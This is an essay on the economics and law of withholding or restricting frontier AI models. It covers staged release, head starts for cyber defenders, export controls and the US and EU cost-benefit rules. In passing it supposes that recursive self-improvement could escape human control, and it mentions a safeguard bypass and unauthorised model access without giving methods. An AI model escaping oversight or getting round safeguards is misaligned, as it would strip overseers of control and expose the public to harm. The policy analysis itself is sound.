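Risk aversion matters little for harms of ordinary size. A loss of $100 billion is about a third of one percent of a $30 trillion economy, and if everyone shared it, hardly anyone would notice. The dollar figure is too low for a harm that halves everybody's consumption, because people value each dollar more when they have fewer. Economists measure this effect with γ (gamma), which is higher when the value of an extra dollar falls faster as people get richer. Halving consumption counts as twice its dollar cost when γ is 2, and three times when γ is 3.

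An analyst who values each death at $10 million can treat 10,000 deaths as a $100 billion harm, and many people would accept that as a rough guide. But there is no credible dollar figure for a permanent loss of political freedom or of human control over AI.

### Testing on a few people first

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out what a regulator should do when it can learn from a limited release. In their model, each household that uses the algorithm gets value u from it and harms everyone by an unknown amount. In the first period, the developer can release the algorithm to all households or only to a test group. The larger the group, the more likely the test is to reveal something about the harm. In the second period, the developer releases the algorithm or withdraws it.

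The best policy is to release the model to everyone at once if the expected harm from one more user, added up over the whole population, is less than what that user gains. If it is more, the regulator should allow a test group. The size of that group depends on the expected future gain from deciding with better information, divided by the expected net harm from adding one more test user now.

Without regulation, developers test on too many people because their ratio is too high. They ignore most of the harm to others, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that they are also more optimistic than the public. With one plausible setting of the model (α = 0.5), the test group grows with the square of the ratio, so a developer whose ratio is four times the regulator's would choose a group 16 times as large, unless a smaller group would guarantee an answer.

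A tax on the harm, which economists usually recommend, fails here. If the regulator taxes actual damage, an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too soon. If it taxes expected damage, it has to adjust the tax for what the developer believes, and a developer can lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator decide whether to require a test and, after the test, whether to approve the algorithm.

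An analyst can set u in this model equal to an estimate of the loss. The model includes no alternative to the algorithm, so for a frontier AI model u should be only what a user gains over the next-best AI model. If a close substitute is available, u is small, and even a modest suspicion of harm justifies a test.

Guerreiro and colleagues present Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of the testing they describe. It partly fits, because Anthropic learned from a restricted group before it opened a model of the same class to everyone. But their model assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, whereas one criminal with a hacking model could do more damage than a million ordinary customers. Security teams at Apple and Google are also a poor sample of the people who would misuse Mythos Preview. Glasswing could provide evidence of how often Mythos Preview finds real flaws,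 but much less evidence of what criminals would do with it.

Guerreiro and colleagues model an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight. Their formula then gives a test group of zero, so a risky algorithm is not released. This case fits a developer deciding whether to publish a model's parameters, because downloadable files are hard to confine to a limited group.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. In their model, as Guerreiro and colleagues describe it, information about the risk arrives over time whether or not anyone uses the technology, so delay is useful. Slow adoption also leaves less of the economy exposed if the damage is permanent. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) says the best path is gradual and convex, meaning slow at first and faster later. Anthropic's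 widening of access between April and June had roughly that shape.

In an earlier paper, the economist Joshua Gans reaches a different conclusion by assuming that people learn about the harms by using AI and can stop using it. Faster adoption can then be better because it brings the information sooner. Much of the disagreement about withholding is over whether the harms can be learned without wide use. Developers can probably study misuse by determined criminals in a laboratory, at least in part, but effects on schools, or on how people treat each other, are much harder to see before millions of people use a model.

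### A head start for defenders

Withholding can also give defenders time to repair their systems, even if nobody learns anything new about the model. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models a bank and an attacker who search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs what it finds, but the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. If the bank gets the AI model first, it can remove flaws before the attack begins.

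How well the bank uses its head start depends on how much it must pay if someone breaks in. Gans finds that full liability, where the bank pays for all the harm, isn't always best. The attacker expects the bank to repair its software, so he hurries, and the bank may spend more on extra defense than it saves. A longer head start weakens this problem because the bank can do the work while the attacker is shut out. If the head start is long enough, full liability is best.

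The loss from withholding the model is treated as the value of making it widely available. When that value is high, a shorter head start and weaker liability for the bank are better. Depending on how that value compares with the harm avoided, the best policy can be to withhold the model, stage its release, or release it at once. Better search tools make staged access the best choice more often but don't necessarily require a longer head start, perhaps because the bank also searches its software faster. These results apply when the bank's initial exposure to attack is small.

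By the same reasoning, another day of delay is worthwhile if it prevents more expected harm than it costs. At the June estimate of $8 million a day, a day's delay would have to cut the chance of a $100 billion harm by more than 0.008 percentage points. The first days of a head start probably cut it by much more, because defenders start with the most important systems.

Project Glasswing offers some evidence on what a head start achieves. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 US firms that had Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, although Anthropic had described checking and patching as the bottleneck.

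The effect on attacks is less clear. Before the program, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves without making anyone safer. Mosk interprets the result as defenders finding flaws that attackers had not reached yet. That is encouraging, because publishing those flaws could easily have caused more attacks. But finding a flaw prevents harm only if an attacker would have found it later, which a few months of data cannot show.

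Mosk's comparison also measures the benefit of having the model rather than of keeping it from everyone else. The 13 firms would probably have found many of the same flaws after an open launch in April. But attackers would have been searching too, and there are no data on how many flaws they would have found.

Early access may help the wrong software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls it sensible to give the largest vendors access first, because Mythos works best on widely used programs like theirs. Mythos is probably weakest on industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software, where an attacker who knows the field could still be dangerous. Mosk found an effect that partly offsets this. Independent researchers who hunt flaws for rewards had to compete with Mythos at the 13 firms, and many turned elsewhere. Those who had worked only on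 these firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

### When copying gets cheaper

A head start lasts only until attackers have a similar model. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models how the head start ends. Once one developer has shown that an ability exists, reproducing it becomes cheaper each year as chips and methods improve and knowledge spreads. As the cost falls, more of the people who want the ability find it worth the money, and the authorities have more people to watch.

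Controls then delay access to an ability for a limited period. Suppose copying the ability costs $100 million today and the cost halves every six months. A criminal group willing to pay $10 million could afford it after about 20 months. An export control that doubles the cost would delay the group by six months, and doubling the cost again would add another six.

The benefit of withholding therefore shrinks while the loss continues. If keeping a model closed cuts the chance of a $100 billion attack by 0.5 percentage points in the first month, the benefit starts at $500 million a month. The middle estimate of the loss from a six-month closure is about $230 million a month. If the effect on risk halves every three months as copies spread, the loss exceeds the benefit after a little over three months.

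Some evidence supports the pattern. Just Security points out that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched US frontier models within months, partly by distilling them, and that at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. It still regards Glasswing as a real chance for defenders. Sytsma argues that controls fail only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. He recommends enforcement methods that don't become much more expensive as the number of people to watch grows.

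He also recommends using the time to secure the later steps needed to turn an AI ability into harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon, for instance, needs materials and equipment as well as advice, and governments may be able to control the materials and equipment long after they have lost control of the models. The 63 days of withholding can therefore be worth a lot or very little, depending on what other people do in that time.

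### Races and mandatory delays

So far, one developer or one regulator has made the choice. Choi and colleagues consider two competing firms that each decide whether to deploy a possibly unsafe technology now or test it first. The first to launch gains market share, and launching shows whether the technology is safe. Because the two technologies are similar, each firm can also learn something about the safety of its own from the other's launch.

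Competition can then lead to two opposite mistakes. If the risk is fairly low, both firms may launch too early for fear of losing customers. If the risk is higher, each may wait to learn from the other's launch, and too few launch. When the risk is high enough, neither launches, and competition makes no difference. So a restriction can be too strict or too weak depending on how dangerous the models are, and to correct the market, a regulator needs to know which mistake the firms are making.

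A fixed waiting period may not be the right correction. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms racing to launch. When a regulator makes each firm wait for a set time after it declares its model finished, the firms declare earlier. A firm that would have launched after 12 months of work, but now faces a three-month wait, stops work after nine months and launches on the same date with a worse model. Qi finds that a minimum quality standard avoids this problem, since firms gain nothing by stopping early.

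The result comes from a still-preliminary paper and rests on two strong assumptions. Qi assumes that firms can't improve a model during the wait, but in 2026 developers used such periods to build filters. He also assumes that better models are safer. That may be true when the harm is wrong medical advice from a chatbot, but it is close to the reverse for hacking, because the 2026 restrictions were a response to models that had become too good at it.

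### Releasing a model before using it to build the next one

Some people think withholding models makes AI more dangerous, mostly because developers can use a model nobody else can see to build the next one. They worry that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could speed up until people no longer understand or control the results.

Anthropic's chief executive shares the worry. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up. He weighed this against the harm of delay, noting that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete halt because he thought it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first,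 but he proposed a law to limit the speed of development.

The proposal includes a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own, starting when it finishes training each model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this 14-day period may lengthen over time.

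Patel supports the waiting period, but his 90 days would begin only with public release, whereas under Amodei's rule a developer could wait out the period while keeping the model closed. If Fable 5 counted as the public version of Mythos Preview, Patel's rule would have barred Anthropic from using Mythos Preview on its successors until 7 September, 90 days after Fable 5's launch. Under Amodei's rule, the wait would have ended by early July at the latest. Patel's rule gives developers a strong reason to shorten the time a model stays closed, which would reduce the loss to users.

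He also argues on safety grounds that if a developer doesn't trust its safeguards enough to let the public use a model, it has even less reason to trust that model to build a more powerful one. He compares withholding a model while using it this way to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. He adds that public use would help developers find faults, show governments what the models can do, and keep one company from gaining too much power in secret.

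Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow unless a rule prevents it. Releasing a model takes work on filters, legal questions and features that AI research doesn't need, and a company racing to build the next model would rather skip that work. Customers also matter less to a company as it devotes more of its computing to its own work. Patel cites an investment fund's leaked letter, which attributes about a third of all Claude use to Anthropic's own staff and systems, compared with under a tenth between January and June. By the fund's estimate, training, experiments and this internal use together take up over 70 percent of the company's computing.

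The strongest reason to doubt Patel is that public release and internal use carry different dangers. A model that follows instructions perfectly is fairly safe with trusted engineers but very dangerous with a terrorist. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that some of the people building the models think the strongest are too powerful ever to release. Patel accepts that developers need time to build safeguards, and his rule would let them release a filtered version, as Fable is of Mythos. But the public would then try only the filtered model, so 90 days without incident would reveal little about the abilities the filter blocks. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds the proposal very convincing overall but doubts that a trouble-free public period would show that a model is safe to use for building its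 successor.

Patel's rule might also make developers rush. The first to launch would be the first allowed to use its model for research, adding to the first-mover advantage that drives the race in Choi and colleagues' model. A minimum safety standard would limit this. Amodei's proposal includes something similar, since the government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

Others think both waiting periods are too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate their effects. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it kept to it throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Lifland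 finds these delays helpful, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that waiting 14 days for each of six more generations of models would add up to 84 days, and argues that Anthropic should stop instead.

Such a wait loses much more than closing one model does, because it delays the benefits of all later models too. Under the formula for a delay that shifts the whole path of benefits, with a discount rate of 0.5 percent a month, a four-month wait loses about 2 percent of their present value. If the catastrophe would destroy the same benefits, the wait breaks even when it cuts the probability of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points, however large the benefits are. For Anthropic's 14 days, the break-even reduction is about a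 quarter of a point. Someone who expects a wait to cut the risk by ten points should therefore want a much longer one, while someone who expects it to change nothing should oppose even two weeks.

### When the size of the surplus stops mattering

A catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy much more than the benefits of AI. The economist Charles Jones (2024) studied how long society should keep using AI if it speeds up economic growth but might also cause human extinction. According to Choi and colleagues' summary, his answer depends crucially on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. The same γ measures both this rate and risk aversion.

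A simplified version of the problem shows why. Suppose that people value a year of life at six times what they spend in it, and that AI would multiply everyone's consumption by g, but only after a single gamble that might kill everybody. With today's consumption set to 1, the value of a year of life after a successful gamble is

u(g) = 6 + ln g, if γ = 1

u(g) = 6 + (1 − g^(1−γ))/(γ − 1), if γ is above 1

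People should accept the gamble if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 6/u(g).

| Consumption multiplied by | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 53.5% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

When γ is 1, bigger gains always justify bigger risks. But when γ is 2, making people a thousand times richer instead of ten times richer raises the acceptable risk by just over one percentage point, and no amount of wealth raises it above 14.3 percent. Near that limit, arguing over whether AI will be worth $10 trillion or $1,000 trillion a year doesn't help decide how much risk to take.

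Longer lives are different, because additional healthy years don't lose value the way additional purchases do. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life and left their incomes unchanged, the same calculation would justify a risk of up to 50 percent. The possible cures in Amodei's first essay are therefore a stronger argument for speed than any gain in income. But the calculation counts only people alive now, and anyone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk.

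Amodei objects to treating AI development as a gamble with fixed odds. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers build AI and how governments regulate it, so the useful question is how to build it. On that view, the percentages in the table are limits on the risk that remains after everyone has taken all worthwhile precautions.

For a single withheld model, the size of the estimated loss hardly matters if the harm avoided could be extinction. If all 340 million Americans died, and each death counted as $10 million, the harm would be $3.4 quadrillion. The benefit of the June shutdown would then have matched the loss if it cut the chance of that outcome by one in 23 million. Even at the high estimate of the loss, a cut of about one in four million would be enough. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, and the same reasoning would justify closing almost any model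 for almost any length of time. Closing a model could also raise the risk by one in 23 million, for instance if its developer misses a dangerous fault that ordinary customers would have found.

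## Cost-benefit rules when a government restricts a model

US agencies must submit an analysis weighing a regulation's cost against the harm it prevents if they expect the regulation to affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, according to the Department of Transportation's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*. The middle estimate of the June loss, $145 million, and the $246 million that firms would have spent on Fable 5 are both above that threshold. But the Commerce Department does not seem to have published any cost estimate for the June directive. It probably didn't have to, because the requirement covers regulations and the directive was an order to one company.

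### The steps in Circular A-4

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets out the method in Circular A-4. OMB finished a new version in November 2023, and the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025 (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*). In *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), the president ordered OMB to bring back the September 2003 version. OMB did so that February, and a White House list of its memoranda from July 2026 shows no later change, so the 2003 version seems to be in force.

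An agency starts with the baseline, its best assessment of the world without the action. If several baselines are plausible, it can report a result for each. Fable 5 was already on sale, so one baseline would be enough. For GPT-5.6, an agency would have to show both a 13-day delay and no delay.

The agency then compares its preferred option with alternatives, including a stricter one and a weaker one. In June, a weaker option was to leave Fable 5 on sale while Anthropic built the classifier that it added in July. A stricter option was to close access to Opus 4.8 as well, since Opus had found the same software flaws in Anthropic's test. Comparing its choice with these options would have forced the department to explain what closing access to only the stronger model achieved.

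The Circular's usual measure of value is willingness to pay, and willingness to accept is a valid alternative. OMB prefers evidence from real purchases to survey answers, so the spending records from Ramp and Vercel would count for more than the Stanford survey. Transfers, such as sales that move to a rival, are recorded separately.

Agencies discount later costs and benefits at both 3 and 7 percent a year. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also restored the 1992 guidance on federal programs, which sets a standard rate of 7 percent. The choice of rate hardly affects the estimated loss from an 18-day closure, but it matters for a rule that makes every later model arrive four months late. That delay would reduce the present value of all future benefits by 1 percent at the 3 percent rate and by 2.2 percent at the 7 percent rate.

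For a rule with yearly effects of $1 billion or more, the agency has to attach probabilities to its estimates instead of giving only low, middle and high figures. A six-month closure, with a middle estimate of $1.39 billion, would reach that threshold. The worked estimate could not yet include these probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each demand curve is.

When an agency can't put a dollar value on a rule's benefits, OMB recommends a break-even calculation, which finds how large the benefits must be to equal the costs. For June, the break-even point was a one-in-700 chance of a $100 billion attack. The Department of Homeland Security has often published break-even calculations for its own rules, so they are possible even when information about threats is secret.

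### An order to one company and a request to another

The duty to publish a cost-benefit analysis comes from President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993, which defines a regulation as an agency statement of "general applicability". An order to one company falls outside that definition. Its concern with exports would not have been enough to exempt it, because Executive Order 12866 excludes military and foreign-affairs rules but covers rules on exporting non-defense goods and services. If the Commerce Department had written a general rule for all models above some level of hacking ability, OMB would probably have reviewed it.

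The order that brought back the 2003 Circular defines regulation more broadly. Its definition covers statements of "general or particular applicability," including administrative orders, so it could have covered the June directive. But the order excludes regulations that concern national security. A security restriction is therefore exempt from its requirements that agencies identify ten old regulations to repeal for each new one and keep within a yearly limit on total costs.

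The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to publish a proposed rule and take comments on it, and it lets companies challenge the result in court. Congress also exempted actions taken under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from most of those provisions.

Little of the directive is public. Digital Policy Alert cites only Anthropic's posts for the directive's start and end. It may not have been in writing, since Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes Anthropic as objecting to a verbal directive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

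Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls the restriction the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. It could apply to foreigners inside the country because US law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export. The firm advised companies to find every internal tool that could send requests to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including automated ones, and to check who used each one. The $145 million figure excludes the cost of this work. If 10,000 companies each spent ten hours on the work at $100 an hour, it would cost $10 million.

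The limit on GPT-5.6 was even further from being covered by the review rules, because it was a request and OMB had no regulation to review. The executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary process for such cases.

Under that order, developers can choose to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" who get it early. One clause bars reading this part of the order as authority for a mandatory license. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order is voluntary in form but creates substantial machinery, including classified tests run by the National Security Agency.

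Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the partners, although news coverage and law firms' summaries usually describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves. Thirty days of government access followed by a 13-day preview like OpenAI's would take 43 days and cost about $344 million at the June rate of $8 million a day. The cost could be close to zero if the government tests the model while the developer is still finishing it.

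Trump considered the harm from delay but didn't estimate it in dollars. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order* reports that he declined to sign an earlier version of his executive order on 21 May because he didn't want anything to "get in the way" of the US lead in AI, and that some in the industry had expected a longer review. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a White House post that rejected oversight of AI models because of its "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The order he later signed doesn't require an estimate of what users lose from a delay. The Commerce Department closed Fable 5 ten days after he signed it.

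### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has a more formal power under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the Act that cover general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. Article 93 lets it request that a developer restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

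The Commission also has to respect proportionality, a general principle of EU law. In *Fedesa*, a 1990 case about a ban on hormones in livestock, the Court of Justice explained that a measure must be suitable for its aim, that it must be the least onerous of the suitable options, and that its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. An estimate of users' losses would be relevant to the last requirement, and the search for a less onerous option resembles the comparison of alternatives in Circular A-4.

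But proportionality doesn't require anyone to calculate a figure. The Commission prepares impact assessments for major legislation but not usually for a decision about one product, and EU judges tend to defer to it on complex technical questions. A developer's main advantage in Europe is procedural. Except in urgent cases, the developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, whereas Anthropic had about 90 minutes. The Commission can also accept binding commitments from the developer instead of imposing a restriction.

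### Whose losses count

Under the 2003 Circular, the main analysis covers citizens and residents of the United States, and agencies report effects on other countries separately. Foreigners living in the United States are residents, so their losses would have counted in June even though the directive targeted them.

This rule makes a restriction on foreigners appear less costly than it is worldwide. If Anthropic had cut off only foreign customers in June, an American analysis would have included little beyond the sellers' lost profit, which was about $38 million out of a worldwide loss of about $70 million.

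OMB's 2023 version of Circular A-4 recommended a global view of whose effects to include, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. *Advice on Guidance*, a peer review of the draft, argued for keeping the main analysis domestic. It accepted that Americans might be willing to pay something for a global count if that made international agreements more likely, but considered the value uncertain. The point about agreements applies to AI, since the United States may want allies to join its controls on models, and they may be less willing to join if it ignores their losses.

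The 2023 version also allowed distributional weights, which count a dollar as worth more to a poorer person:

weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

Here η is the same measure as the γ used earlier for risk aversion, and OMB set it at 1.4. At that value, a $5 loss to someone with a quarter of the reference income would count as about $35. The peer review recommended using weighted figures only as a supplement, because a single weighted total can hide how much of the result comes from efficiency rather than distribution. Under the 2003 version, agencies describe who gains and loses without weighting the total.

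Giving more weight to poorer people's losses might well reduce the estimated loss from the June shutdown. More than half of the $145 million was lost profit, which falls on shareholders, who tend to be richer than average. The same weighting would raise the estimate for a restriction that mainly affected poorer users, who may be willing to pay little for a model because they have little money, not because it is of little use to them.

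The discount rate determines how much weight an analysis gives to later generations. A $100 billion harm 50 years from now is worth about $37 billion today at 2 percent, the standard rate in the 2023 version of the Circular, $23 billion at 3 percent and only $3.4 billion at 7 percent. A higher rate therefore raises the estimated cost of delaying AI and lowers the present value of the distant harms that a delay might prevent. The 2003 Circular allows an extra calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations, and an analysis of a restriction meant to prevent a permanent harm should include one.

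### Late access in poor countries

*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (August 2026), an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, shows how large the losses could become for the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries other than China. It assumes that machines take over nearly all work in the leading economies within 15 years, that growth there then reaches 18 percent a year, and that poorer countries follow the same path ten years later.

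Poor countries automate later because a firm automates a task only when a machine costs less than a worker. In the essay's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where a worker costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, where a worker costs $2,000. If machines are ten times less competitive in a poor country and their cost halves every three years, that country automates about ten years later.

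On these assumptions, average income in the poorer countries after 25 years is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. Cutting the lag by one year is worth $42.6 trillion at a 4 percent discount rate, more than a third of the world's yearly output. Coefficient Giving also weights income, counting a 1 percent rise in one person's income for one year as worth $500, whatever that person earns. An extra dollar therefore counts as $1 for someone earning $50,000 a year and as about $12 for someone earning $4,200, the average in these countries.

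These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to a closed model, because the essay's lag is in putting AI to productive use rather than in getting access to models. Applying them for eighteen days at $42.6 trillion a year would give $2.1 trillion, about 14,000 times the worked estimate for June. The essay's example is a friend in Benin who uses ChatGPT all the time. Most of the lag comes from low wages, expensive capital and unreliable electricity, which a shutdown in California doesn't affect.

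A lasting ban on access from poor countries would be more serious. If it lengthened the lag by one month, the loss would be about $3.6 trillion under the essay's assumptions. Even if those assumptions have only a 1 percent chance of being right, the expected loss would be about $36 billion, more than four times the high estimate for a six-month closure. But a ban might not lengthen the lag at all, since firms in those countries could still use open-weight models.

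The assumptions are also open to doubt. Most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to growth, and the essay cites an IMF scenario in which sub-Saharan Africa gains about 4 percent in total over ten years. By the essay's own account, its main point matters much less if robots can't do most physical work. On the other side, Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thinks ten years may be too short because many poor countries never fully adopted earlier technologies. The essay ranks catch-up growth second to preventing catastrophes caused by AI, so it is not an argument against restrictions that prevent them.

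### Analysis first, or action first

Loveless, an export lawyer, finds the government's case for the June directive persuasive. If officials thought bypassing Fable 5's safeguards could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop the export at once and settle the technical questions later. Nobody can take back what an attacker has already learned from a model. A full analysis can take an agency months, while the shutdown lasted less than three weeks.

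Anthropic's objection was mostly about procedure. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the process to be transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Loveless asks how serious a flaw must be to justify a recall, who decides, and on what evidence. In this account, neither side asked for an estimate of what users would lose.

Others have wanted such estimates for security policy in general. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied break-even analysis to the extra money the United States spent on domestic security after the attacks of 2001. They found that the extra spending would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year like the failed car bombing in Times Square to pay for itself. Their figure depends on how much damage such an attack would do, but readers can change that assumption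 and recalculate, which they can't do when a government publishes no figures.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Clinton's order already has a procedure for emergencies, in which an agency acts first, tells OMB as soon as it can and completes as much of the analysis as is practicable. Commerce could do the same for an order to one company. It would not need a full study. Two economists working for a week might cost the government $20,000, compared with a loss of about $8 million for each day that Fable 5 stayed closed. They could publish four things without revealing how an attack works:

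- The date the restriction starts, the date or condition that will end it, and what the agency believes the developer would have done otherwise.
- The alternatives that officials considered, such as a stricter filter or a ban on one kind of request, with a sentence on why they rejected each.
- The break-even probability for a harm of a stated size. The evidence about the threat may be secret, but the arithmetic need not be.
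- The model's daily sales before the restriction, rounded and split between US and foreign customers, and the models that customers used instead. Developers have the sales figures, and Greenberg Traurig advised companies in June to keep records of when they lost access and which substitute they used.
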